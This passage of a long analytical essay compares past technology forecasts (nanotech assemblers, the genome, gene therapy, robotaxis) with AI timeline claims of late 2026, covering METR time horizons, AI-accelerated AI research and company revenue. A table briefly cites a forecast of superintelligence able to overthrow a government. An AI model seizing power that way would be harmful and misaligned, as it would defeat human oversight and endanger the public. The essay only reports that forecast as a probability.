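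The ledger's verdict on Altman is probably too harsh, since he wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce. Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by that September, so some companies were putting agents to work. Todd's view of the company leaders is milder than the ledger's verdict. He thinks a good rule would have been to assume that anything a leader promised within six months would take six to eighteen months.

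### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, another forecast of fast progress. It described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman during 2027. They have since checked the forecast in unusual detail, and have stressed that 2027 was the year they thought most likely and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events through the end of 2025. They found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so nine months of real time covered about six months of the scenario. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, gives 75%, but they trust that method less. By July 2026, newer data had raised their main estimate to about 75% too, a pace at which a year of the scenario takes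 about 16 months.

Different parts of the scenario ran at different speeds:

- The authors had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best model reached 74.5%.
- They had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.
- They predicted revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year for the leading company at the end of 2025, and OpenAI was at about $20 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion, against a predicted $38 billion.
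- The length of coding task that AI could handle grew at 1.04 times the pace of their model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error.

In November the authors changed their view again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this would put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so the lead is far from certain. Still, a 25% shortfall in pace is small compared with the misses on robotaxis or gene therapy.

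### Do the misses follow a rule?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, observed that models were getting more impressive at the rate optimists predicted but more useful at the rate sceptics predicted. This suggests that AI systems generally achieve test results earlier than forecast but are deployed later than forecast. The tournament forecasts fit this pattern, as do the forecasts about radiologists and robotaxis.

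Revenue does not fit this pattern. It depends on customers finding AI useful enough to pay for, yet the 421 forecasters for 2025 expected only about half the real figure. Todd adds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI was also assisting with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. SWE-bench is an exception in the opposite direction, since two sets of forecasters overestimated how well AI would do on that test.

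A better guide is how much has to change for a forecast to come true. AI can win an Olympiad medal, solve a famous problem or bring in more revenue by succeeding in a few places, and its developers can pick the easiest ones. To replace radiologists or write 90% of the world's code, it has to succeed nearly everywhere, including in hard cases and with reluctant customers. This would explain why Brin's forecast, which required only some passengers somewhere, did better than Musk's, which required a million cars. It may even explain the SWE-bench result. Epoch AI found that the models it had tested could together solve 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more than all of them combined.

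This rule has exceptions too. A model had to solve nearly every problem on FrontierMath to reach 94%, and one did so years before most of Todd's panel expected. Simon's chess forecast required only one victory, which came 30 years later than he predicted. He also had no record of steady progress to extend, whereas forecasters since 2021 have had one and have often expected progress to slow down. Some errors have nothing to do with speed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* lists the prediction that freely available models would fade as the clearest miss in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027.

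Some of the apparent difference between forecasts about tests and forecasts about deployment may also reflect who made them. Survey organisers mostly ask researchers and superforecasters about tests, while company leaders volunteer dates for products they hope to sell.

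## What the mistaken forecasts had in common

A good explanation of why technology forecasts fail also has to fit the forecasts that proved accurate or too cautious. Salesmanship, which people often blame, doesn't fit them all. Carmakers who promise driverless cars have cars to sell, and geneticists who promise cures need research grants. But Francis Collins also needed research money when he predicted the $1,000 genome for 2030, and he was about 16 years too cautious.

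Five other causes are plausible. Forecasters may treat proof that something is possible as evidence of when it will happen. They may forget how rarely every step in a long series succeeds. They may have to guess a fact of nature that nobody has measured, and guess wrong. They, or the people who quote them, may drop a condition that the forecast depended on. Or they may word the forecast so vaguely that no outcome could prove it wrong.

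### Ten forecasts and six causes

The first six forecasts in this table failed, and events met or overtook the last four. A major cause of failure should appear often among the first six and rarely among the last four.

| Forecast | Outcome | Feasibility treated as a schedule | Many steps in turn | Fact of nature guessed | Condition dropped | Rewards for optimism | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
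| Molecular assemblers by 2000–2025 | None yet | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Number of human genes | Average early bet three times too high | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Powerful genetic tests for common illnesses by 2010 | Mostly weak tests | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Gene therapy for virtually every disease by 2019 | A few dozen diseases at most | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
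| Human-level AI by 1980–2000 | Not by then | Partly | Unclear | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| A million robotaxis by 2020, no need for new radiologists by 2021 | Neither | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Human genome sequence by 2005 | 2003 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| $1,000 genome by 2030 | 2014 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gene editing in the clinic by 2040 | 2023 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
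| AI solves a great mathematical problem by 2054 | 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |

These marks are judgements made by someone who already knows how the forecasts turned out, which makes it easy to find a cause behind every failure. Ten hand-picked cases can be evidence against a simple explanation, but they aren't a good enough sample to measure how much each cause matters.

The failed forecasts differed most from the successful ones in treating evidence that something was possible as evidence of when it would happen. Forecasts about assemblers are the clearest example. Living cells show that molecular machines can exist, but not how long engineers will need to build different ones. Similarly, French Anderson saw genes work in a few cells and predicted a treatment for virtually every disease, and Geoffrey Hinton saw programs read scans and concluded that hospitals could stop training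 radiologists.

There is some wider evidence for this cause. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that expert forecasts named the most events that later happened, while quantitative forecasts were the most accurate. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on one reader's search through old predictions, also gives the impression that futurists were often right about what was possible but too optimistic about dates.

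Genetic testing counts against this explanation. Tests for common illnesses went on sale by 2010, as Collins had predicted, but most patients learned very little from them. Drexler is an awkward case too, because knowing about the mistake evidently didn't prevent him from making it. He warned in 1986 that people can know what is possible without knowing how fast it will come, and then gave a range of dates anyway.

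The forecast for gene therapy is the best example of one that needed many steps to succeed in turn. If a forecaster gives each of six steps an 80% chance, from delivering the gene to finding someone to pay for it, the chance that all six succeed is only 26%. But the Human Genome Project also had many steps, and it finished early. Gene editing had to pass trials like those for gene therapy, yet reached patients long before the date two British specialists had allowed for.

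How many steps are new seems to matter more than how many there are in total. Gene therapy researchers had already solved some of the steps that gene editing needed. With three of the six steps solved, the chance of finishing rises from 26% to 51%. The genome project's leaders could also shift resources to a late step.

The best explanation for the errors about the number of human genes is that forecasters were guessing at an unknown fact of nature. The bettors in the GeneSweep pool had no schedule to keep and very little money at stake, yet all of the roughly 460 bets were too high. Collins's forecasts about testing also depended on a guess, that a few gene variants explain much of the risk of most common illnesses. Joyner and Paneth call this the "common disease/common variant" hypothesis. With a bigger budget, researchers could have tested the hypothesis sooner, but they could not have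 made it true.

AI researchers had to make a similar guess when a survey asked them when AI would solve a great mathematical problem, because nobody knew how hard that would be for a machine. Their median answer was 28 years too late. Wrong guesses about nature can therefore produce very large errors, but they explain why so many of the errors were optimistic only if the guesses themselves tended to be too optimistic. Geneticists' guesses did, because the disease genes they had managed to find by the 1990s were mostly those with large effects.

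The weakest of the six explanations is that the forecasts came with conditions that were later dropped. The best example is Drexler's answer to Al Gore in 1992. Gore had asked about a well-funded programme, but a magazine later reported Drexler's 15-year estimate as certain. However, gene therapy had money and hundreds of trials and was still late, and a law against genetic discrimination did not improve the tests Collins had forecast.

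A larger collection of forecasts, all military, also suggests that unmet conditions did not spoil many predictions. Kott and Perconti ignored conditions when they scored these forecasts, so frequent failures of this kind should have produced a low average score. The average was 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

Vague wording keeps forecasters from discovering their errors, though it doesn't cause those errors. Collins could count his slide as a success because tests were "available", and then predict another revolution in medicine. Luu noticed that the futurists with the worst records seldom examined their errors and used a few apparent hits to promote their next predictions. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was more explicit, attaching a degree of confidence to each date, but its dates kept slipping anyway.

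None of the four successful forecasts in the table is vaguely worded, but that proves little. A vague forecast could not have been included in those rows, because nobody can show that events have overtaken it.

### Rewards for optimism

Every row of the table shows, at least partly, rewards for optimism or a field that attracts optimists. These can't by themselves explain why some forecasts were too early and others too late, but they may have made all the predicted dates earlier. Without them, Collins might have predicted the $1,000 genome even later than 2030.

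Gene therapy is again the strongest evidence for this explanation, because Kenneth Culver promised Congress large savings while asking it for research money. The $1,000 genome and the 1995 *Wired* panel, in which Drexler gave one of the later dates, are evidence against it.

Comparing people who forecast the same things is more informative. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used two large surveys of future technologies, one in Germany in 1993 and one in Austria in 1998. Respondents rated their own knowledge of each subject, and those who claimed to know more were more optimistic. Among the top experts, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. They underestimated the difficulty of turning an idea into a product and getting people to use it. Most of the forecasts about medicine and robotaxis went wrong in the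 same way.

Rewards seem to explain the gap between business and universities. The effect of knowledge is harder to interpret, because people who know a subject well usually also have a career in it. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* describes forecasters who had no product launch to promote and who estimated the chance that other laboratories could repeat published experiments. They gave a chance of at least 75% in 63% of forecasts about studies in their own area, compared with 51% of forecasts about other studies. They were no more accurate about their own area, and may have been slightly worse. Working on a subject seems to make people more hopeful about it, even when they have little to gain from saying so.

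People who are hopeful about a field are also more likely to enter it, as seems to have happened with researchers working on human-level AI.

### Forecasts meant to mobilise people

Some scientists reply that these forecasts were never meant to be accurate. They see a bold prediction as a way to inspire people, guide their work, and later measure what they have achieved. Eric Green of the US genome institute made this case to GEN when the magazine reviewed Collins's predictions. He said that many people had thought the goals of the Human Genome Project unreachable, but the project reached them ahead of schedule. Geneticists concluded from this that daring goals speed up research.

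The project's history supports only part of this. Its planners set a date of 2005 and finished two years early, so a date that outsiders thought bold turned out to be cautious. This suggests that an ambitious goal helps when it comes with a realistic date and $3 billion in funding, but it doesn't show that setting too early a date helps. The $1,000 genome supports Green better, because the institute named a research programme after the price and companies reached it early. But the researchers had a target and grants to pursue it, and a date as distant as 2030 can hardly have hurried them. Drexler's early dates did not bring him the organised programme he wanted. Mobilising people for one project can also draw them away from another. The 1995 review panel feared that gene therapy would do this to research on ordinary drugs.

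Funding gives scientists a reason to keep making such promises. In *The Language of Life*, a review of Collins's book of the same name, the philosopher Zwart (2010) describes how scientists moved their hopes to the next project, sequencing each patient's own genome, when the genome sequence did not transform medicine. He calls this "displacement", Freud's word. He finds three claims in Collins's book that are hard to reconcile: that a revolution is under way, that concrete progress so far is modest, and that breakthroughs are certain to come soon.

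Collins compared the finished sequence to the top of a mountain, from which researchers would rush down into a valley of discoveries. Zwart objects that this comparison leaves out funding, since later research needed continuing public support just as the sequencing had. A field that depends on such support has to make new promises before the earlier ones have come true. Zwart does not dismiss the promises as tricks to raise funds, and Collins acknowledged in the book that an immediate transformation of medicine had never been realistic, because basic discoveries usually take decades to change practice.

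Green wants predictions both to inspire and to serve as a standard of achievement, but these aims conflict. If the dates are deliberately too early, even good progress will look like failure. The genome institute handled this sensibly in 2020 by saying outright that most of its ten predictions for 2030 were unlikely to come fully true. Patients and investors who read Anderson's forecasts in the 1990s had no such warning.

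### Are these failures typical?

Ten well-known cases can't show how often such forecasts fail, but several researchers have scored larger collections. One of the best known comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The panel gave high marks to the use of computers throughout business and to cheap worldwide communication, and very low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

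*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) compared the results with the confidence that Kahn and Wiener had expressed. The panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, whereas Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of them. That sentence is ambiguous, but their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations and calls them even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means chances of 17% to 83%. Kahn and Wiener must therefore have given the hundred very likely innovations chances above 83%. On that reading, they expected nearly twice as many successes as they got.

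The study by Fye and colleagues came out of a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts first checked 310 forecasts and extended the work in 2012. They collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific and complete enough to assess, and checked 1,055 against later evidence.

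Between 2001 and 2005, the editors of MIT's *Technology Review* consulted leading experts and named 40 technologies that they said would soon have "a profound impact on the economy". Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up the sales of each, mostly for 2015, but seven were too vague to have a measurable market.

| Collection | Forecasts scored | Share right | What counted as right | Direction of the errors |
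|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000*, scored by Albright | 100 | About 45% | Happened by 2000 | Too optimistic, but early arrivals count as right |
| Futurists scored by Luu | Three of eight futurists had enough clear predictions | 3%, 7% and 10% | Came true as stated | Mostly too optimistic |
| Fye and colleagues | 310, later 1,055 in the wider project | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length, early or late | Too early and too late equally often |
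| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 76%, 81% or 89% | Existed anywhere by 2020, or was a promising line of research | Mostly too optimistic, but early arrivals count as right |
| Funk | 33 of 40 | 12% | Sales above $10 billion | Too optimistic about those listed, blind to eight others |

The success rates run from 3% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from how the forecasts were scored. Kott and Perconti got three results from the same 81 forecasts. The average mark, with partial credit, was 76%, while 81% of the forecasts were at least half true and 89% pointed to a line of research that had made significant progress and still attracted investment. By that last standard, a 1995 forecast of molecular assemblers would count as correct today, because CBN Nano Technologies is making progress on mechanosynthesis and has investors. The scorers were also senior Army scientists judging military technology,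 and because the paper came out two years before the 2020 deadline, some of their marks relied on predictions.

Ray Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who grades his predictions. He has claimed that 86% were right, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked a list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as evidence and found 7% correct. One of the failures was a 2001 forecast that, within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Kurzweil put the gain at the time at almost half a year per year, but the American figure was about 0.2. By 2016, 15 years after the forecast, he had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

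A deadline such as "by 2000" also hides excessive caution, because a technology that arrives long before 2000 still meets it. Fye and colleagues used a margin of 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, which treats early and late arrivals alike. This gave a 20-year forecast a window 12 years wide and a five-year forecast a window of only three, yet the long forecasts did worst. The forecasters were too cautious as often as they were too hopeful. That balance may not hold for technologies that never arrive, since they have no arrival date to compare with the forecast.

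A forecast's score also depends on the year it is scored. Funk counted natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, as a disappointment because its sales in 2015 were between $1 billion and $5 billion. Since then it has produced ChatGPT and its rivals, and two companies alone have passed $100 billion in annualized sales. *Technology Review* was right about the technology but not the timing, since "soon" turned out to be about 20 years. Personal genomics, another of its choices, had sales of less than $1 billion in 2015.

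The magazine overlooked smartphones, cloud computing, tablets and five other products that each had sales above $10 billion by 2015. Funk blames the editors' assumption that new industries grow out of university science, noting that their descriptions focused on the research and the professors doing it. The editors came close to treating a laboratory result, which shows that something can work, as a sign that a large market would soon follow.

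Hit rates also don't measure how hard the questions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, mainly because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's rash ones. As Muehlhauser points out, a forecaster can always score well by sticking to easy questions, and most collections of forecasts have no simple alternative method to compare them with. The defence project did compare its forecasts with random guesses, and most forecasting methods did better, but Muehlhauser did not find the model of random guessing convincing.

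Even with these problems, the collections agree that predicted dates more than ten years away are often wrong, and that forecasts about computing and information are more accurate than forecasts about everything else. In Kott and Perconti's collection, the 38 forecasts about information technologies averaged 0.87 and the 43 about physical technologies averaged 0.65, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Albright's panel found the same difference. The mistaken forecasts about assemblers and gene therapy therefore look fairly ordinary for long-range forecasts of physical and medical technology, except that assemblers are still so far off. The collections are only a rough guide to how well insiders forecast, because many of the forecasters were outside commentators.

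Energy forecasts come closer to a test of insiders, and there the usual error is too much caution. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts, made up to ten years earlier, of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. Some came from experts who gave a range of possible costs, and others from simple formulas in which the cost falls at a steady rate, either each year or each time total production doubles. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC, one of the institutes involved, reports in its summary, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the middle estimates were too high for five of the six technologies.

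Six technologies from one industry are a small sample, and the researchers suspect that government policies and growing markets sped up progress in all six. But other studies have found errors in the same direction. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most energy-economy models have overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how fast it would spread. *Are we too pessimistic* (Vatankhah Ghadim et al.) reviewed the assumptions in 40 studies and found those for large solar plants and batteries too pessimistic.

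Yet the forecasters in the 2022 tournament were much too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The most likely reason for the difference is that factories were already making solar panels and batteries in huge numbers, while clean hydrogen and carbon removal had hardly begun to grow. Costs tend to fall as manufacturers make more. DNA sequencing was also an established business when its price fell faster than Collins expected, whereas nobody has yet made an assembler to improve on.

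## How current AI timeline claims compare with the earlier forecasts

AI companies already sell products and improve them every few months, so their industry has more in common with DNA sequencing than with molecular assemblers. The comparison gives more support to forecasts that AI will take over AI research than to forecasts that it will cure most diseases or do most people's jobs. AI could take over AI research inside a few companies, on their own computers. To cure diseases or do most jobs, it would also have to deal with patients, factories, regulators and customers, as genomic medicine did.

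### The main claims in late 2026

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. That period has begun. AI has arguably reached this level in parts of mathematics, but nobody has shown that it has in most fields.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had achieved an "automated research intern" on schedule in September and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The automated researcher would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in November that AI might greatly speed up the development of new models as early as 2027. He also urged AI companies to agree on a limit to development, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times, 2026).

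The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has moved its dates closer. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

Three other forecasts drew attention that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) gave up his earlier view that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a dangerous superintelligence within a year at one in three, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project that he expects a longer wait (Patel 2026, *AI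 researchers debate what we should do next*).

| Forecaster | What will exist | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not given |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not given |
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | "Likely" |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
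| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Late 2027 | 1 in 3 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Not given |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | 2030 | Not given |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 | 50% |

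Several of these claims could come true together, because they describe different events. For example, a company might have an automated researcher in 2028, and the economy might still need human workers in 2040.

The forecasts from the AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland and colleagues are also campaigning for a pause. If they succeed, their forecast will no longer apply, as happened with Drexler's forecast, which assumed a well-funded programme. They stated the condition in advance, so a fair scorer should accept it, but anyone who repeats "2027" without it is making a stronger claim than they did.

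Working at an AI company does not reliably lead people to predict early dates. Erdil works at one and gives a late date, while Patel, a podcaster, gives an early one. Similarly, Drexler had the most to gain from assemblers but gave one of the later dates in the 1995 *Wired* panel.

Forecast dates for AI have also been moving closer, whereas the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's slipped by about a year every year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would lay off all its software engineers before giving it up. Erdil had told Patel in 2025 that AI would need about 30 years, until about 2055, to do everything people can do remotely. His 2040 date for full automation is about 15 years earlier.

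### The features compared

| Feature | Molecular assemblers | The genome | AI | Effect on the AI claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | None toward a complete assembler | Letters sequenced, price per genome | Length of task that AI can do | More reliable than for assemblers, less than for sequencing |
| Products and revenue | None | Sequencing machines | Over $100 billion a year | More reliable |
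| Investment | No dedicated programme for decades | About $3 billion for the sequence | Hundreds of billions of dollars | More reliable |
| Several routes | Yes, with the same hard steps ahead | Two ways to assemble the sequence | Many companies, similar methods | Little difference |
| Example in nature | The ribosome | Not needed | The human brain | No difference |
| Speeding up its own development | Hoped for | Very little | Perhaps twice the old pace at one company | More reliable, if the estimate is right |
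| Clear test of success | Rare | Clear for the sequence, vague for medicine | Often hard to check from outside | Less reliable than for sequencing |
| Trials, factories and institutions | Factories | Essential for medicine | Essential for most uses outside computing | Less reliable for wide effects |

The features in the table can't be added up into a score, because a feature can matter more for one claim than another. For instance, revenue helps pay for an automated AI researcher but does little to shorten a clinical trial.

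### A steep trend with no agreed finish line

Most forecasters use METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can handle. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon has been doubling about every four months, which is about eightfold growth a year. By comparison, the price of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year in its fastest decade.

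But a $1,000 genome was itself the goal, whereas nobody knows what time horizon would let AI replace a researcher. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) acknowledge that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough to replace even programmers. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary for an automated coder from three years to one because a new model had impressed him.

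If time horizons double every four months, that threefold cut moves the date by only about six months. Many measurement errors would also move it only slightly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that differences between the people METR timed could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would move a date by about five months. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

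A change in the growth rate would matter much more. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Forecasters shouldn't assume that the next tenfold increase will be as easy as the one from 3 minutes to 30.

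Real work is also messier than the tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that the people it timed were like new employees who didn't know the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with records of research inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's records for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam's figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

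If the tasks AI can complete in real work were always 33 times shorter than those it can complete on benchmarks, real work would reach any given task length about 20 months after the benchmarks did. That delay would make little difference to a forecast for 2040 but would ruin one for 2027. Naam thinks the delay will be longer, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. But that evidence covers only four months, and some of the failed tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Anthropic, which has published less detail, may also be ahead of both companies.

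OpenAI's announcements show how much depends on how success is measured. The company's definition of a research intern included tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company published figures two months later showing that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running finished models. Both announcements can be accurate, because a system that sometimes finishes a three-day task "can" do such tasks. Collins counted genetic tests as "available" in much the same way.

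The AI Futures Project's definition is more precise than OpenAI's but harder to check. It depends on whether a company would rather give up its AI or its human researchers, which outsiders can't easily know and the company is unlikely to test. The genome project had promised something easier to check, a sequence that was 99.99% accurate and free to everyone.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In 1985 Drexler hoped that automated engineering would speed up the arrival of assemblers, but nobody had built the automation. AI companies have now automated some of their own research. Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to figures that Patel cites. OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work, Fortune reports.

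METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, came from an 11-week study between August and October. Much of the evidence involved tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times.

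Readers can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Yet the assessment was the main reason the AI Futures Project moved its dates, and it was the first piece of evidence in Patel's essay. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says it persuaded many others too (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). The forecasts of November 2026 are therefore no more independent of one another than the bets on the number of human genes were.

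The estimate also surprised the people who relied on it. Lifland and colleagues interpret it as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The model may have been wrong, but the measurement may be wrong instead. Suppose METR's method would report such a speed-up 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who started at 4% should then raise their probability to only 27%. Those error rates are invented, and the figures from inside the companies should raise the probability further, but the example shows why even one careful report may not justify moving a forecast so far.

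Even if the speed-up is real, it may not continue. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep finding large improvements with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, because he thinks there is too little evidence for it. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. He expects that once AI does all the research, it will quickly overcome weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do.

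Patel supports the faster view by comparing AI research with mathematics. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing that it could ask deep new questions. Patel argues that AI research needs such questions even less, because a company mostly wants to know whether a new training method works and can find out by trying it. As an example, he cites a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

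His argument is strongest where experiments need little compute. When a test requires training a large model, the number of chips limits how many ideas anyone can try, so choosing the right ones matters more. METR tested this kind of judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. But METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

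Nobody has measured the return on automated research, just as nobody had measured the number of human genes before the genome was sequenced. Enthusiasm and money can't change what that return is. But companies are gathering evidence about it every month, so by the end of 2027 forecasters should know much more about it than Drexler learned in decades about his own proposal.

### Money, rival companies and the brain

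Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Growth has since slowed at Anthropic, where revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47% in the third, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). If sustained for a year, the third-quarter rate would still increase revenue about 4.7-fold.

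The best explanation for the absence of assemblers is that the steps toward them weren't profitable. Protein designers' commercial work led away from assemblers. AI companies earn money from coding agents that also help them build the next model, so their commercial work leads toward automated AI research.

Investment in AI is also much larger. Fortune reports that Anthropic alone has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 300 times the cost of the Human Genome Project, before adjusting for inflation. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in August that he expected total capital spending on AI to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. If AI forecasts fail, the forecasters can't easily blame a lack of funding. But gene therapy was also well funded, and lenders may lose patience before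 AI technology is ready.

If one AI company fails, the others can carry on. But they all train large neural networks in similar ways, so a basic limit on that method would stall all of them at once, much as the step from soft to hard machines could stall every route to an assembler.

The human brain proves that intelligence is possible, just as the ribosome proves that molecular machines are, but we can't infer from it when AI will arrive. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky had the same proof, and their forecasts for AI were decades too early.

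### Fast like sequencing or slow like medicine

The case that AI resembles sequencing rests on its steep, measurable progress and on how freely its first users can adopt it. Sequencing laboratories could buy a faster machine without first persuading doctors or insurers, and an AI company can likewise use a new model for research the day it is ready. Forecasters underestimated how fast the price of sequencing would fall, and recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test results.

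The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI's effects will come slowly in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. The essay also cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

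*What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk on the website named after the essay, divides the process into four phases. The last and slowest is adaptation, when organisations change how they work. The talk argues that this takes decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering, where people took up coding agents early. Genomic medicine supports this view. Tests that predict how patients respond to drugs existed by 2010, yet doctors still write most prescriptions without them.

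A Carnegie Endowment paper on jobs contrasts this position with that of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who expect AI to do many work tasks reliably within five to ten years. People who share their view have two good replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. One is that AI revenue has grown much faster than we would expect for a technology that takes decades to catch on. The other is that a good enough AI could adapt to an organisation by itself. For example, it might learn how a hospital works and explain its results to a nervous doctor, which a genetic test can't do.

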